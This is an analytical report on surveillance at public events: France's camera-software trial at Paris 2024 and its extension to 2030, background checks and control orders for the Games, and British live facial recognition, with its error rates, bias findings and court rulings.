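The Olympics were a poor test of the software. So many police, soldiers, stewards and volunteers were on the ground that automatic alerts added little, and the Paris police used fewer than ten cameras at most of their sites. The software seemed more useful at ordinary matches and concerts, which had fewer staff.

### Results by task

Performance varied widely between tasks. The verdicts below come from the Comité d'évaluation and from Dumont and de La Gontrie.

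| Task | Verdict | What the software had to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion, movement against the flow | Broadly satisfactory | Someone inside a marked zone, or crossing it the wrong way |
| Crowd density | Broadly satisfactory | More people in a zone than the threshold allows |
| Crowd surges | Uncertain, with very few alerts | A sudden movement of many people |
| Abandoned objects | Uneven | A still object that no one is looking after |
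| Weapons | Uneven, tested only in Cannes | A small object, often partly hidden |
| Fires, people on the ground | Very unsatisfactory | A small flame, or a person lying after a fall |

Intrusion and crowd density take little interpretation to detect. The software identifies intrusion by finding a person inside an area that a technician has marked as closed, and it estimates density by counting people. Both are common image recognition tasks, and an operator can adjust the threshold if alerts come too often.

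A fall is harder to recognise because the software has to tell a person lying down from everything else on the pavement. During calibration in Paris, it confused people with any object of a similar size and raised so many false alarms that the police dropped the task before using the system live. Results for fires were also very poor, probably in part because a new fire is small, has no fixed shape and can resemble a lamp or a reflection.

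When the software looked for abandoned objects, it made the opposite mistake and took seated homeless people for luggage. Someone who sits against a station wall for hours, perhaps under a blanket, resembles a forgotten bag in the features the software could use, which were a compact shape and a lack of movement. Homeless people could therefore get repeated attention from camera operators and station staff. No one designed the rule to single them out, but it affected them more than travellers passing through.

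Of SNCF's 270 abandoned-object alerts, 168 (62 per cent) were false. That rate was disappointing because real abandoned bags are common in stations, though it would be excellent for a system that looked for attackers. Detecting abandoned bags mattered to the organisers because a suspicious bag can require bomb disposal officers and delay thousands of spectators.

### Correct alerts that nobody needed

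The committee distinguished technical false alarms from operational ones. In a technical false alarm, the software misidentifies something in the picture, such as mistaking a person for a bag. In an operational false alarm, it identifies the event correctly, but the event does not matter. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the Olympic rowing site, the software monitored a river bank closed to the public and correctly detected two intrusions, both by police patrols.

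According to RATP, its operators received 1,569 correct alerts during the Olympics, of which 14, or fewer than one in a hundred, were of operational interest. Over the 20 days the system ran, that was about 78 correct alerts a day and a useful one roughly every day and a half.

At the Cannes Festival, 37,194 alarms led to no intervention on the ground. One municipal police officer at a time watched the system around the clock for 13 days, and an alarm sounded about every 30 seconds on average. No officer could have examined every alarm properly at that rate, so human review, the law's main safeguard, became nominal. Cannes used the experience to calibrate the software better for its events later that year.

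RATP's operators coped better. They set aside nearly all the alerts, including correct ones. They could do this easily because they were looking at a picture of the event. France's national human rights commission had warned in June 2024 of the opposite problem, that operators might follow the machine's instructions instead of checking them.

Few alerts in the trial led to action. Dumont and de La Gontrie reported one intervention by the Paris police and seven by SNCF, mostly for intrusions. In one case, SNCF's security staff reported a person who had entered a closed tunnel. In another, an alert showed someone on the tracks in the Eurostar area of the Gare du Nord, and police caught the person further on. Neither RATP nor Cannes reported anyone for an offence or arrested anyone after an alert. The trial cost about €110,000 per intervention, though much of that went on setting up and testing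 the system.

Better software would probably remove many of the technical errors. The committee expected newer tools, which combine image recognition with large language models, to perform very well, and they should be able to tell a seated man from a suitcase. They would not remove the 1,555 RATP alerts that were correct but of no operational interest.

Screening for hostile intent adds a further problem, because the software must recognise a relevant action and also infer whether the person means harm. Someone in a closed corridor may be lost, drunk, looking for a toilet or planning an attack, and the camera may record much the same picture each time. The software struggled to detect a dropped bag, which gives little reason to trust a machine to infer a person's purpose. Better image recognition would not by itself reveal that purpose.

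The French trial tested single events, and supporters of behavioural software can argue that combinations could be stronger signs of hostile intent. This is plausible, since leaving a bag in a crowd and hurrying away is more suspicious than doing either alone. The trial produced no evidence about such combinations because the law did not let the software trace a bag to its owner.

### Why missed events went almost uncounted

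To find out how many events the software missed, staff would have had to watch the same footage and compare it with the alerts. The Comité d'évaluation asked several times for such checks on a sample of the footage, but only some users did them, and only occasionally, citing a lack of time and staff. The committee accepted this explanation for crowd surges but was less sympathetic about simpler tasks.

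At Vaires-sur-Marne, the police checked whether other patrols had entered the closed area that day only when the committee asked. None had, so the software had detected both patrols that entered. SNCF searched its incident reports for events that the software should have detected but missed, and found none. It also examined crowding at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, but none of the cameras set to measure density covered the crowded area. SNCF was analysing about 300 of its 11,000 station cameras in the Paris region, so even flawless software would have missed most of what happened.

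The committee had also wanted staff to stage events, for example by abandoning a bag, entering a closed area or simulating a fire. Such tests avoid the problem with FAST's role-players, because a suitcase that a police officer leaves on a platform looks the same as one that a traveller forgot. They would have been an easy way to measure sensitivity, but the trial ended without good figures even for bags.

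### What the evaluators, users and critics concluded

The committee included officials from the services that used the software as well as independent members, and relied heavily on figures from the users. It described the operational benefit as limited but real. It concluded that neither the design nor the operation of the trial, as it stood, infringed civil liberties, but that the public was not well enough informed. CNIL inspectors also found that the users had generally kept to the purposes the law allowed. The Paris police failed to follow procedure at the start of the Olympics, when they published the order authorising the software five days after they had begun to use it.

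The committee's finding on liberties covers the restricted system it saw. The committee treated the fear that this system was a first step towards more intrusive tools as a separate question, and left politicians to decide whether to end the trial, extend it or make it permanent.

All four users wanted to keep the software, or at least extend the trial. Their enthusiasm is understandable despite the few interventions, because SNCF has about 70,000 cameras in its stations and trains and only a few dozen people to watch them. Even a mediocre alert may show an operator something that no one would otherwise have seen. But wanting to continue is weak evidence that the software made crowds safer, especially when users had not counted what it missed.

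Dumont and de La Gontrie thought the results too limited and fragmentary to justify either keeping the system permanently or abandoning it. They recommended a longer trial with better evaluation, more training for operators and more information for the public. They also raised the possibility of using the software beyond sporting, recreational and cultural events.

In November 2024 the Defender of Rights, an independent authority that protects people in their dealings with public bodies, called for vigilance over public services' use of algorithms. The committee linked this call to wider fears about privacy. The association La Quadrature du Net objected in *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) to a "strategy of small steps", in which each limited trial accustoms people to the technology and prevents a real debate about whether to have it at all. It also pointed out that officials had found the required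 level of risk at Taylor Swift concerts, a music awards ceremony and Paris Saint-Germain football matches.

### An experiment until the end of 2030

The trial expired on 31 March 2025. Parliament had tried to extend it through an amendment to a transport security bill, but the Constitutional Council ruled on 24 April that the amendment had no connection, even an indirect one, with the original bill (La Quadrature du Net, 2025). According to the Assemblée nationale, article 35 of the bill for the 2030 Winter Games, which France is to host, then revived the trial and extended it into 2027.

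Parliament extended the experiment again before that date. In July 2026 it adopted a wide-ranging public order law known as RIPOST, and the Constitutional Council upheld most of it on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). Article 50 of the law, which has since appeared in France's official journal, extends the experiment until 31 December 2030, so police will be able to use the software at the Winter Games.

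The text published by the Assemblée nationale also extends the trial to buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, whether or not an event is taking place. The interior minister, who will list these places, had not published the list by early September. For places under permanent risk, permission to use the software lasts as long as permission for the cameras. It lasts up to three months for places at risk because of exceptional circumstances and, as before, up to one month for events, and is renewable in both cases. Article 50 leaves in place the bans on facial recognition and on links with other files, and the software may still look only for events specified in advance.

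This history supports part of the small-steps objection. France extended the software's use to more places and for longer periods after an evaluation that could not show whether it worked. La Quadrature du Net also doubted whether the evaluation committee would be reappointed. But parliament voted on each extension, the Constitutional Council blocked one, and three years after the original law the software is still not allowed to recognise faces.

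The same RIPOST law moves more clearly from events towards people. Article 45 lets police intelligence staff test software on records from number-plate readers for three years, to detect vehicle movements that may reveal organised crime or vehicle theft. As under the Olympic law, an alert may only draw attention and cannot by itself justify a decision about anyone. But the software will look for journeys that suggest an offence, which is a judgement about the driver. The government will not publish the decree that sets the search criteria.

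## Paris 2024: background checks and movement restrictions on individuals

Besides using camera software to detect events in the Paris crowds, the French state took measures against named people. It ran background checks on everyone who was to work, compete or otherwise take part at an Olympic site, but not on spectators. It also ordered 547 people to stay within a small area, usually a single municipality, because intelligence services thought they might commit a terrorist attack. *Bilan des jeux olympiques et paralympiques dans le domaine de la sécurité* (Martineau and Peu, 2025) gives detailed figures on both measures. It was written for the National Assembly's law committee by Éric Martineau, who sits with a centrist group, and Stéphane Peu, who sits with a left-wing one.

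### From application to refusal

French law lets the government designate a major event as exposed to a risk of terrorism. Anyone entering its sites, other than as a spectator, must then pass a background check. In 2023 Parliament extended this rule to athletes and other participants, and to fan zones where crowds watch on screens. It also required organisers to follow the authorities' opinion of each applicant, which had been only advisory.

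When someone volunteers to guide spectators at a stadium, the organisers send the volunteer's name to SNEAS, the national service for security checks. Its software, ACCReD, searches about fifteen government files at once, including the list of wanted people, police records of past cases, a register of people reported for radicalisation and a domestic intelligence database. The software shows only whether the volunteer appears in them, and SNEAS approves those who don't.

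If the search produces a hit, a staff member must review it. Julien Dufour, the head of SNEAS, told the MPs that his staff could not object to someone merely because a file contained their name. They consult the service that keeps the file, such as the police or an intelligence agency, and weigh what they learn against the job the applicant would do, so the same record might rule out one job but not another. They may object only if the applicant's behaviour is liable to endanger people, public security or the state. If they object, the organisers must turn the applicant away.

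Reviewers often lacked the facts they needed. When a name turned up in police records, they had to obtain the case papers, which might contain evidence in the applicant's favour. Prosecutors controlled access to those papers. SNEAS had no standing permission to see them in 17 court districts and did not know whether it had permission in another 31. Some requests went unanswered. Staff cannot refuse someone on a file entry alone, so Martineau and Peu worried that staff might approve people they should have refused. Staff could also refuse people they should have approved. *Les libertés à l’épreuve des grands événements* (2025), an opinion from France's national human rights commission (CNCDH), cited the data protection authority's finding that the police records were plainly out of date.

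Staff were also short of time. SNEAS carried out 98 per cent of the Games checks in 2024, many at short notice, and stayed open day and night for seven weeks.

### What the funnel shows

| | Games checks, 2022–2024 | Games checks, 2024 only | Other checks, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | 1,204,650 | 1,176,838 | 1,375,643 |
| Hits | not given | 198,290 | 99,308 |
| Adverse opinions | 6,772 | 6,669 | 5,202 |
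| Adverse opinions per 100 checks | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

(One person can produce several hits. The adverse opinions in the last column are the year's total minus those for the Games.)

The 2024 figures show that, contrary to critics' accusations, SNEAS did not automatically refuse people whose names came up. There were about 30 hits for every adverse opinion on a Games applicant. Even if people with hits averaged three each, SNEAS would still have approved about nine in ten of them.

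Martineau and Peu also concluded that the figures did not support the charge of arbitrariness. But the totals would be the same whether the service refused one flagged person in ten for good reasons or bad ones. Someone would have to examine a sample of the refusals to tell which was the case, and the two MPs had no access to the files.

SNEAS based 57 per cent of its objections on criminal matters, 35 per cent on intelligence and 9 per cent on administrative information. Many of the objections therefore resembled ordinary job vetting more than predictions that someone would attack.

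For the opening ceremony on the Seine, the security zone included streets, shops and homes along the river, so SNEAS also checked residents, local workers and visitors. It applied a higher threshold to them, ignoring criminal records and considering only terrorism, potentially violent radicalisation and links to a violent movement. It objected to 296 of about 420,000 people. The Paris police, who had the final say, confirmed 146 of these objections.

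The police and SNEAS disagreed about half of the people SNEAS had flagged. Martineau and Peu stressed that police had followed more than 95 per cent of all SNEAS's opinions, but nearly all of those opinions were approvals. A court ruling may partly explain the disagreement. On 1 July 2024 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that people who lived or regularly worked in the zone were entitled to a pass if they applied for one.

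### Refusal without reasons

SNEAS did not tell refused applicants why it had objected. Many lost money they had counted on, and some had to discuss their private lives with employers who wanted an explanation they could not give. The Court of Justice's 2022 judgment gives air passengers in the EU better protection, at least in law.

Some people with no convictions suspected that SNEAS had refused them because of their politics. Hugo, whose case the MPs took from the news site Mediapart, had joined "two or three" demonstrations by the climate group Extinction Rebellion and said that police had never arrested him. Dumortier (2026), in *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO*, wrote that accounts collected by La Quadrature du Net suggested some applicants had lost their places because of their activism. The human rights commission, where Dumortier is a legal adviser, pointed out that some of the files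 record political, religious and trade union activities.

Dufour explained that some groups had announced plans to take action during the Games, and that a volunteer would have privileged access to the venues. This is a reasonable worry about a committed member of such a group standing beside a race course, but a much weaker reason to refuse someone who has been on a few marches. A protest that interrupts a race is also very different from the terrorism that justified the checks. If SNEAS had given Hugo its reasons, he could have disputed them or offered to work somewhere less sensitive. Because it did not, nobody outside the service knows whether he guessed them correctly.

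Only 39 people, about one in 170 of those refused, asked SNEAS to reconsider, and nine succeeded. Six people went to court. By the time of the MPs' report in March 2025, judges had rejected one case and closed two without a ruling, and three were still pending.

The organisers' refusal notices did not mention how to appeal or by when. The Paris police withheld the pass without sending a notice. Martineau and Peu accepted that so few people might have appealed because they did not know their rights. If everyone refused had asked SNEAS to reconsider and had succeeded as often as those 39 people, SNEAS would have reversed about 1,560 refusals. The true number of mistakes may well be lower, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but no one has measured it.

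### Confined for what they might do

The government confined 547 people using individual control orders known as Micas (*mesures individuelles de contrôle administratif et de surveillance*). Parliament created these orders provisionally in 2017 to replace house arrest under the state of emergency that followed the 2015 attacks, and made them permanent in 2021. The interior minister can issue them without a judge's prior approval. The same law does require a judge's approval to search a suspect's home, and judges granted 626 of 683 requests before and during the Games.

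The minister may use the orders only to prevent terrorism, and two conditions must hold:

- There must be serious reasons to think that the person's behaviour poses a particularly grave threat to security and public order.
- The person must either have regular contact with people or organisations that incite, assist or take part in terrorism, or support ideas that incite or glorify it.

Neither condition requires an offence or evidence of a plan.

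Before the Games, the ministry used about 126 restriction orders a year. In May 2024 a ministry circular told officials to consider some form of restriction for everyone they were actively monitoring through the radicalisation register, which holds about 5,000 names. The intelligence services proposed 698 orders. The ministry's lawyers turned down 122, mostly because the facts were old, and officers served 547.

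All 547 orders imposed the stricter of the law's two main sets of restrictions, which only 64 per cent of people under orders outside the Games had faced. About three-quarters of the people were confined to a single municipality, and 97 per cent had to report to the police every day. The minister also banned 310 of them from particular Olympic sites. The orders were to last 92 days on average, but the ministry lifted 171 early, after the sport or the closing parade had ended. A breach carries up to three years in prison, and by November 2024 courts had issued 52 convictions for breaches during the Games.

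Forty-four of the 547 were minors. Only 106, or 19 per cent, had a terrorism conviction, compared with 270, or 47 per cent, of the 577 other people who have received such an order since 2017. The share for both groups together is 33 per cent. The ministry had shifted towards people whom an intelligence service thought dangerous but no court had convicted of terrorism.

Nicolas Klausser, who studies these orders at the French research agency CNRS, told the MPs that the people newly placed under them included associates of convicted terrorists and people who had left prison years earlier without receiving an order. The ministry did not necessarily choose badly, because requiring a conviction would have excluded anyone like Salman Abedi, whom MI5 knew only through a closed file and a few later reports. But the change made the orders depend more on intelligence that the people under them could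 not examine.

### Unsigned notes as evidence

The evidence for an order comes in a "white note", a summary by an intelligence service that identifies neither its author nor the service. Judges accept a note if the ministry discloses it in the proceedings and it states precise facts that the person has not seriously disputed. The European Court of Human Rights also accepted their use in 2023. The state can use these notes to act on secret information without exposing an informant or an investigation.

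The notes are very hard to rebut. If a note describes a man as a regular visitor to an extremist, he can deny it, but he cannot question whoever saw him. Vincent Brengarth, a lawyer who gave evidence to the MPs, said that the notes often amounted to mere assertions. According to CNCDH, the ministry's lawyers have only the note, so they cannot answer a judge who asks for more detail. The commission concluded that the person becomes "presumed guilty" and has to prove the note wrong.

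A third of the people under Olympic orders (178) challenged them in court. Lower courts suspended or annulled 52 of the contested orders, 30 completely and 22 in part. That is 29 per cent, compared with 4 per cent (12 of 270) outside the Games. Martineau and Peu called the rate markedly higher than usual. Appeals were still pending in 34 cases in January 2025, so the final figure may differ.

In the partial rulings, judges accepted that the person met the legal test but changed the terms, usually by shortening the order so that it ended with the Games. Some adjusted the area or the reporting times to fit the person's job. Even if only complete annulments count, the rate is 17 per cent, about four times the usual rate.

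The complete annulments mostly concerned old facts or poorly documented contacts, and many of the rulings mentioned imprecise notes. Annulments do not directly measure false alarms, because judges decide whether an order meets the legal test, not whether the person would have attacked someone. In some cases the ministry had no doubt that a person with a psychiatric disorder was dangerous, but could not show that the person supported terrorist ideas. Still, the high annulment rate is consistent with the low share of convictions. The services probably reached weaker cases as they went further down their lists.

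Winning in court did not always undo the harm an order had caused. Police served some orders at workplaces, in front of colleagues, and many people could not get to work for weeks. A UN special rapporteur cited by CNCDH reported that people kept criminal convictions for breaching orders that judges later found unlawful. Some had only reported late to the police station.

### Why a quiet Games proves little

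The Games passed without a terrorist attack. The only major incident was the sabotage of high-speed railway lines just before the opening ceremony. Interior ministry officials told the MPs that the restrictions had helped to keep the event safe. Martineau and Peu gave most of the credit to the people on the ground. On each day of competition, these included 30,000 police and gendarmes, 10,000 soldiers and 16,000 private guards.

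Nobody can observe how the Games would have gone without the restrictions, and the absence of an attack is weak evidence that they worked, because an attack was unlikely anyway. Suppose the chance of an attack without the restrictions was 10 per cent. The chance of a peaceful Games was then 95 per cent if the restrictions halved the risk and 90 per cent if they did nothing. By Bayes' rule, the peaceful outcome multiplies the odds that they halved the risk, rather than did nothing, by 95/90, or about 1.06. The factor is only 1.11 even for the hypothesis that they removed the risk entirely. The outcome therefore gives people almost no reason to change their view of the restrictions, whether they thought them useless or vital beforehand.

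This argument also applies to the background checks. The outcome would have looked the same whether SNEAS kept an attacker out of a stadium or refused 6,772 people who would have done no harm.

The authorities left some flagged people unrestricted, which provides slightly better evidence. Police did not confirm SNEAS's objections to 150 people in the opening-ceremony zone, and no attack occurred there. By the rule of three, no attacks from 150 people is still compatible with a true rate of attackers of up to 2 per cent, which would be alarmingly high. As with Quiet Skies, it would help to know how many flagged people later faced terrorism charges, including those left unrestricted.

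The restrictions may also have made later attacks harder to prevent. France's territorial intelligence directorate, one of the services that request the orders, told the MPs that repeating the policy outside exceptional circumstances would be undesirable. The orders had revealed to some people that officers were watching them, and those people might become more secretive without abandoning their beliefs.

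### The defence and the commission's objections

Martineau and Peu defended the orders as lawful and, on the whole, proportionate to the threat. Ministry lawyers had rejected some of the proposals, judges had corrected excesses, and the ministry's legal director had told them that the Olympic orders concerned only Islamist terrorism. An order cannot last longer than 12 months in total, so Martineau and Peu proposed letting the ministry separately ban people from events if they had reached that limit and still met the legal test.

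In its opinion, adopted unanimously on 14 October 2025, CNCDH mainly criticised the government for pursuing "zero risk", which it considered futile, at the expense of people whom officials had singled out for their real or supposed religious beliefs, their origin, or their political and trade union activities. It did not deny that terrorists threaten such events. It feared that officials treated even loose ties to a strict form of Islam as suspicious, and thought that former prisoners who received new orders years after their release faced something like a life sentence. UN experts had asked France for an independent review in February 2025 and had received no answer.

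The MPs and the commission disagree about how much judges can correct afterwards. The MPs thought the annulments showed that judicial control worked, while the commission cited research that found judges almost always accepted the unsigned notes. Both claims can be true, since judges upheld 71 per cent of the contested Olympic orders and 96 per cent of the other contested orders.

Someone confined for three months as a precaution cannot show that they would have stayed peaceful, whereas a criminal defendant can show that someone else committed the crime or that no crime took place. If the confined person does stay peaceful, officials can credit the order. Shorter and milder restrictions reduce this injustice but do not remove it.

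Courts accepted that the Games changed the balance. A judge in Amiens found that one order met the legal conditions only because of the special context of the Games. The expected-cost rule gives the same result, since more potential victims justify acting on a smaller probability. The commission replied, in effect, that the government controls the context. Ministers decide which events count as major, and in 2023 they included the lemon festival in Menton, a town on the Riviera.

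The commission also opposed a clause in the bill for the 2030 Winter Games, then before Parliament. The clause would have let the interior minister ban people from major events who met only the first of the two Micas conditions, without evidence of contact with terrorists or support for their ideas.

### The same orders against protesters

In autumn 2026 the interior ministry used the orders against left-wing activists. Dozens received them in the weeks after 17 October, when looting and violence against the police broke out during a wave of protest over the cost of living. The recipients included environmental, antifascist and pro-Palestinian campaigners, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Le gouvernement utilise la répression antiterroriste contre la contestation sociale* (2026). In *Des militants interdits de manifester*, Pereira (2026) interviewed a teachers' union member who had been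 unable to join the demonstrations.

Migevant-Lepine (2026), in *Au tribunal, le ministère de l'Intérieur n'est pas venu justifier les mesures*, reported that orders for the last two weekends of October lasted only 24 or 48 hours, so most expired before a judge could hear a challenge. A law student received hers on a Sunday, for a demonstration held the day before. Judges reviewing the Olympic orders had been able to shorten them or change their terms, but once the October orders had expired, judges could only rule on whether they had been lawful.

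The ministry argued that far-left groups were calling for acts of terrorism, and cited the violence of 17 October. It sent nobody to the hearing in Paris on 10 November, where the public rapporteur, a magistrate who gives the court an independent opinion, recommended annulling all three orders under review, which concerned the law student, a philosophy student and a photojournalist. A week later, Lyon Mag's *Lyon : une mesure antiterroriste contre un militant annulée* (2026) reported that the administrative court in Lyon had annulled an order against a far-left sympathiser because the ministry had established neither a grave threat nor a link to terrorism.

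## Live facial recognition at British public events

British police use live facial recognition in shopping streets, at football matches and at the Notting Hill Carnival in London, whereas French law forbade facial recognition by the Olympic cameras. The technology compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist. It matches identities, so any prediction of harm is made in choosing whom to put on the list.

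### From the watchlist to the officer

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) compiles a new watchlist for each deployment, no more than 24 hours in advance, and deletes it afterwards, according to the force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. Software converts each photograph on the list into a template, a string of numbers that describes the face. When someone walks past a camera, the software finds the face in the video, makes a template of it and compares it with every template on the list.

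Each comparison produces a similarity score. If a score reaches a threshold the police have set, officers nearby receive an alert showing the camera image beside the watchlist photograph. They decide whether the two look like the same person and whether to stop the passer-by. If they do stop the person, they can check their identity with questions or documents. If nobody on the list matches, the system deletes the passer-by's template at once.

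The threshold sets the trade-off between false alerts and missed targets. A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts, because the software compares each passer-by with more people who might look similar.

A watchlist can include people the police are looking for for very different reasons. Jacques (2025) reported in *MPS to use live facial recognition cameras at Notting Hill Carnival* that the 2025 list would include people wanted by the police, missing people and people under sexual harm prevention orders, which courts impose to restrict those who pose a sexual risk. Officers want to arrest people in the first group and may want to protect those in the second. Only the orders depend on a judgement about future harm, which a court makes.

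### Cardiff, 2017

South Wales Police tried live facial recognition at the Champions League final in Cardiff on 3 June 2017, when about 170,000 people came to the city. The system produced 2,470 alerts, of which 2,297 (93 per cent) were false. When the figures became public the following year, the force blamed poor-quality photographs supplied by other bodies, including UEFA and Interpol. It said that nobody had been arrested because of a false alert.

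The explanation is plausible, since a blurred photograph can resemble many faces. But the force chose to load those photographs and accepted the threshold that let them produce alerts. About one alert in 14 was correct, and officers had to dismiss the rest. That is still far better than the one in 890 for the imaginary stadium system that looked for attackers, because wanted people are much more common than attackers and the police already have their photographs.

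### What improved

The Met's early results were also poor. The South West Londoner analysed its deployment records and found that seven of only eight alerts in 2020 were false, or 87.5 per cent. By 2025 the share had fallen to 0.56 per cent.

Between those dates both forces adopted newer software and had the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, test it. The laboratory's 2023 report described trials in which volunteers whose photographs were on a watchlist walked past police cameras among the public. At a threshold of 0.6, the system recognised 89 per cent of them. It wrongly matched about one passer-by in 60,000 when the watchlist held 1,000 faces, and one in 6,000 when it held 10,000. This kind of test avoids the weakness of the FAST trial, because a volunteer's face is the same whether or not the police want that person.

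The laboratory's figures also show how much the threshold matters. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) begins with four deployments in early January, when about 61,000 faces passed the cameras and the watchlists held about 16,840 people. At a threshold of 0.6, the laboratory's rate would imply about 17 false alerts. The Met set the threshold at 0.64 and recorded 33 alerts, none of them false. The stricter setting presumably also let more wanted people pass unrecognised, but nobody can count them on an ordinary street.

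Results outside London look similar. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists five deployments between 19 December 2025 and 14 January 2026 that together scanned about 86,000 faces and produced 42 alerts. The force recorded none of the alerts as false. It arrested 14 people but took no action after another 14 alerts.

### One trial, two error rates

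The British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations in a pilot that produced one alert, which was false. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) called the figures almost "laughable". The false-alert rate was 100 per cent as a share of alerts, but only about 0.0003 per cent as a share of faces scanned.

The Met reported the same rate per face for a year it considered a success. The alert total in the table comes from *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025).

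| | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False share of alerts | False alerts per face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Transport Police pilot | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.0003% |
| Met, year to September 2025 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.5% | 0.0003% |

Harmless passers-by ran the same tiny risk of a false alert in both cases, but the Met's cameras also found about 2,000 people who were on its list, while the railway cameras found nobody. The rate of false alerts per face scanned is the relevant measure for a passer-by worried about a wrongful stop. The share of alerts that are false is more useful to an officer deciding how far to trust an alert, or to anyone asking whether the scanning was worthwhile.

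The Metropolitan Police confusingly uses "false alert rate" for two different measures. In its deployment records, the term means the share of alerts that were wrong. In its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the "exceptionally low" rate of 0.0003 per cent is calculated per face.

### Who gets wrongly flagged

Eight of the Met's ten false alerts that year concerned black people. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the force said that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on the proportion of black people among those scanned. If half were black, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about one time in 18, and the Met's claim would be fair. If a quarter were black, it would happen about one time in 2,400.

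Both biased software and the makeup of the watchlist could cause more false matches among young black men. The software more easily confuses people of the same sex, age and ethnicity, so a watchlist with many young black men on it gives a young black man more chances to be misidentified, even if the software works equally well on every face.

The National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant difference in errors by ethnicity or sex at a threshold of 0.6, but at 0.58 and below, black volunteers were significantly more likely to be wrongly matched. The laboratory later found much larger gaps in a different system, which police used to search stored photographs for a face from a source such as a shop camera. At a low threshold, searches for white people produced a false match 0.04 per cent of the time, against 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for black people.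 The rate was 9.9 per cent for black women and 0.4 per cent for black men. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has since tested a replacement that it describes as free of bias, and police forces can adopt it from 2027. These results do not apply to the live cameras, but they show that a general assurance about facial recognition means little unless it specifies the software and the threshold.

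False alerts have usually had mild consequences. The Met said that officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. It also says it has never arrested anyone because of a false alert.

Shaun Thompson, a community worker who campaigns against knife crime, had a worse experience in 2024. According to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*, the system mistook him for his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him when he refused, although he had shown them several identity documents. The software's mistake was understandable, but the documents should have led the officers to correct it. Instead they kept trusting the alert, as the National Research Council had feared reviewers would. Thompson does not appear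 in any count of wrongful arrests, so such counts understate the harm.

### Notting Hill Carnival

Notting Hill Carnival draws huge crowds to west London on the last weekend of August. In 2025 the Metropolitan Police placed live facial recognition cameras at two points on the approaches. The force's *Carnival sees a reduction in serious violence as officers make 528 arrests* reports that the cameras led to 97 alerts and 61 arrests, including that of a man suspected of stabbing someone five times with a machete. Officers also stopped 30 registered sex offenders to check that they were obeying their conditions.

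The Metropolitan Police used more cameras in 2026, both at Notting Hill Carnival and around it. Its *Notting Hill Carnival policing operation* reports 214 alerts, 121 arrests and 86 registered sex offenders stopped, but gives no figure for false alerts or faces scanned. The arrests and stops together account for roughly 200 of the alerts, so few can have been false.

The checks on sex offenders were the part of the operation closest to predictive screening. Officers stopped these 86 people because their past offences suggested a risk, not because the police wanted to arrest them. The software may have identified all 86 correctly, but only seven, or 8 per cent, were arrested for breaking their conditions or notification requirements.

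A yield of 8 per cent is still respectable for a short conversation with someone already under court supervision. The checks may also encourage others to comply. Away from Carnival, cameras in Lewisham picked out a convicted stalker, and officers found that he was using a browser that hid his search history, in breach of a court order. He went to prison for 20 months.

Serious violence at Carnival fell in 2025, and the Met partly credited the cameras. It had also deployed 7,000 officers each day, set up knife arches and used extra search powers, so it is not possible to tell how much the cameras contributed. Before the 2026 event, the Met imposed bail conditions on more than 330 people to keep them away. These bans rely much more on prediction than the camera alerts do, although police could impose them only on people they had arrested.

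### Bridges v South Wales Police

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police after its cameras had probably scanned him twice, on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and outside a defence exhibition in March 2018. He was not on either watchlist. He lost in the High Court, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on three of his five grounds.

The force's policy failed because it left too much to individual officers. The European Convention on Human Rights allows the police to interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law", which requires rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The court found that the policy did not properly settle who could go on a watchlist or where officers could put the cameras. The watchlist categories included suspects and missing people, but also two that almost anybody could fit: people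 whose presence at an event caused "particular concern" and people who were simply of interest for intelligence purposes.

The force had also prepared an inadequate data protection assessment, because it had wrongly assumed that it was not infringing anyone's right to privacy. It had breached its duty to consider equality as well, because it had never checked whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. Its supplier would not disclose the training data. The court held that the police had to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, and that having an officer review each alert did not remove that duty. It did not find that the software was biased.

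The police won on proportionality. The court agreed that the benefits were potentially great and the effect on Bridges negligible. Bridges argued that the court should also weigh the effect on everyone else the cameras had scanned, but the judges replied that negligible effects on many people do not add up to a serious one. Critics of mass scanning reject this step because they think a street where the police can check everyone's identity is different in kind from one where they check a few people. The court also rejected Bridges's objection to the police's policy document on sensitive data.

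Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, brought the next major challenge, against the Met's policy of September 2024. They argued that it still gave officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to look for. On 21 April 2026 the High Court found that the policy complied with the rights to privacy, free expression and peaceful assembly, as Local Government Lawyer reported. Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* quoted the judges as saying that the risk of racial discrimination had been "no more than faintly asserted". That remark concerns the argument put to them and does not explain why eight of the ten false alerts were for black people.

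### Arrests, consent and longer lists

The police case for the technology rests mainly on arrests. The Metropolitan Police's cameras led to 962 in the year to September 2025, more than a quarter of them connected with violence against women and girls. The force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* puts the total at more than 2,100. Many of those arrested had been wanted for a long time, one for nearly ten years, and officers would have taken much longer to find them by other means.

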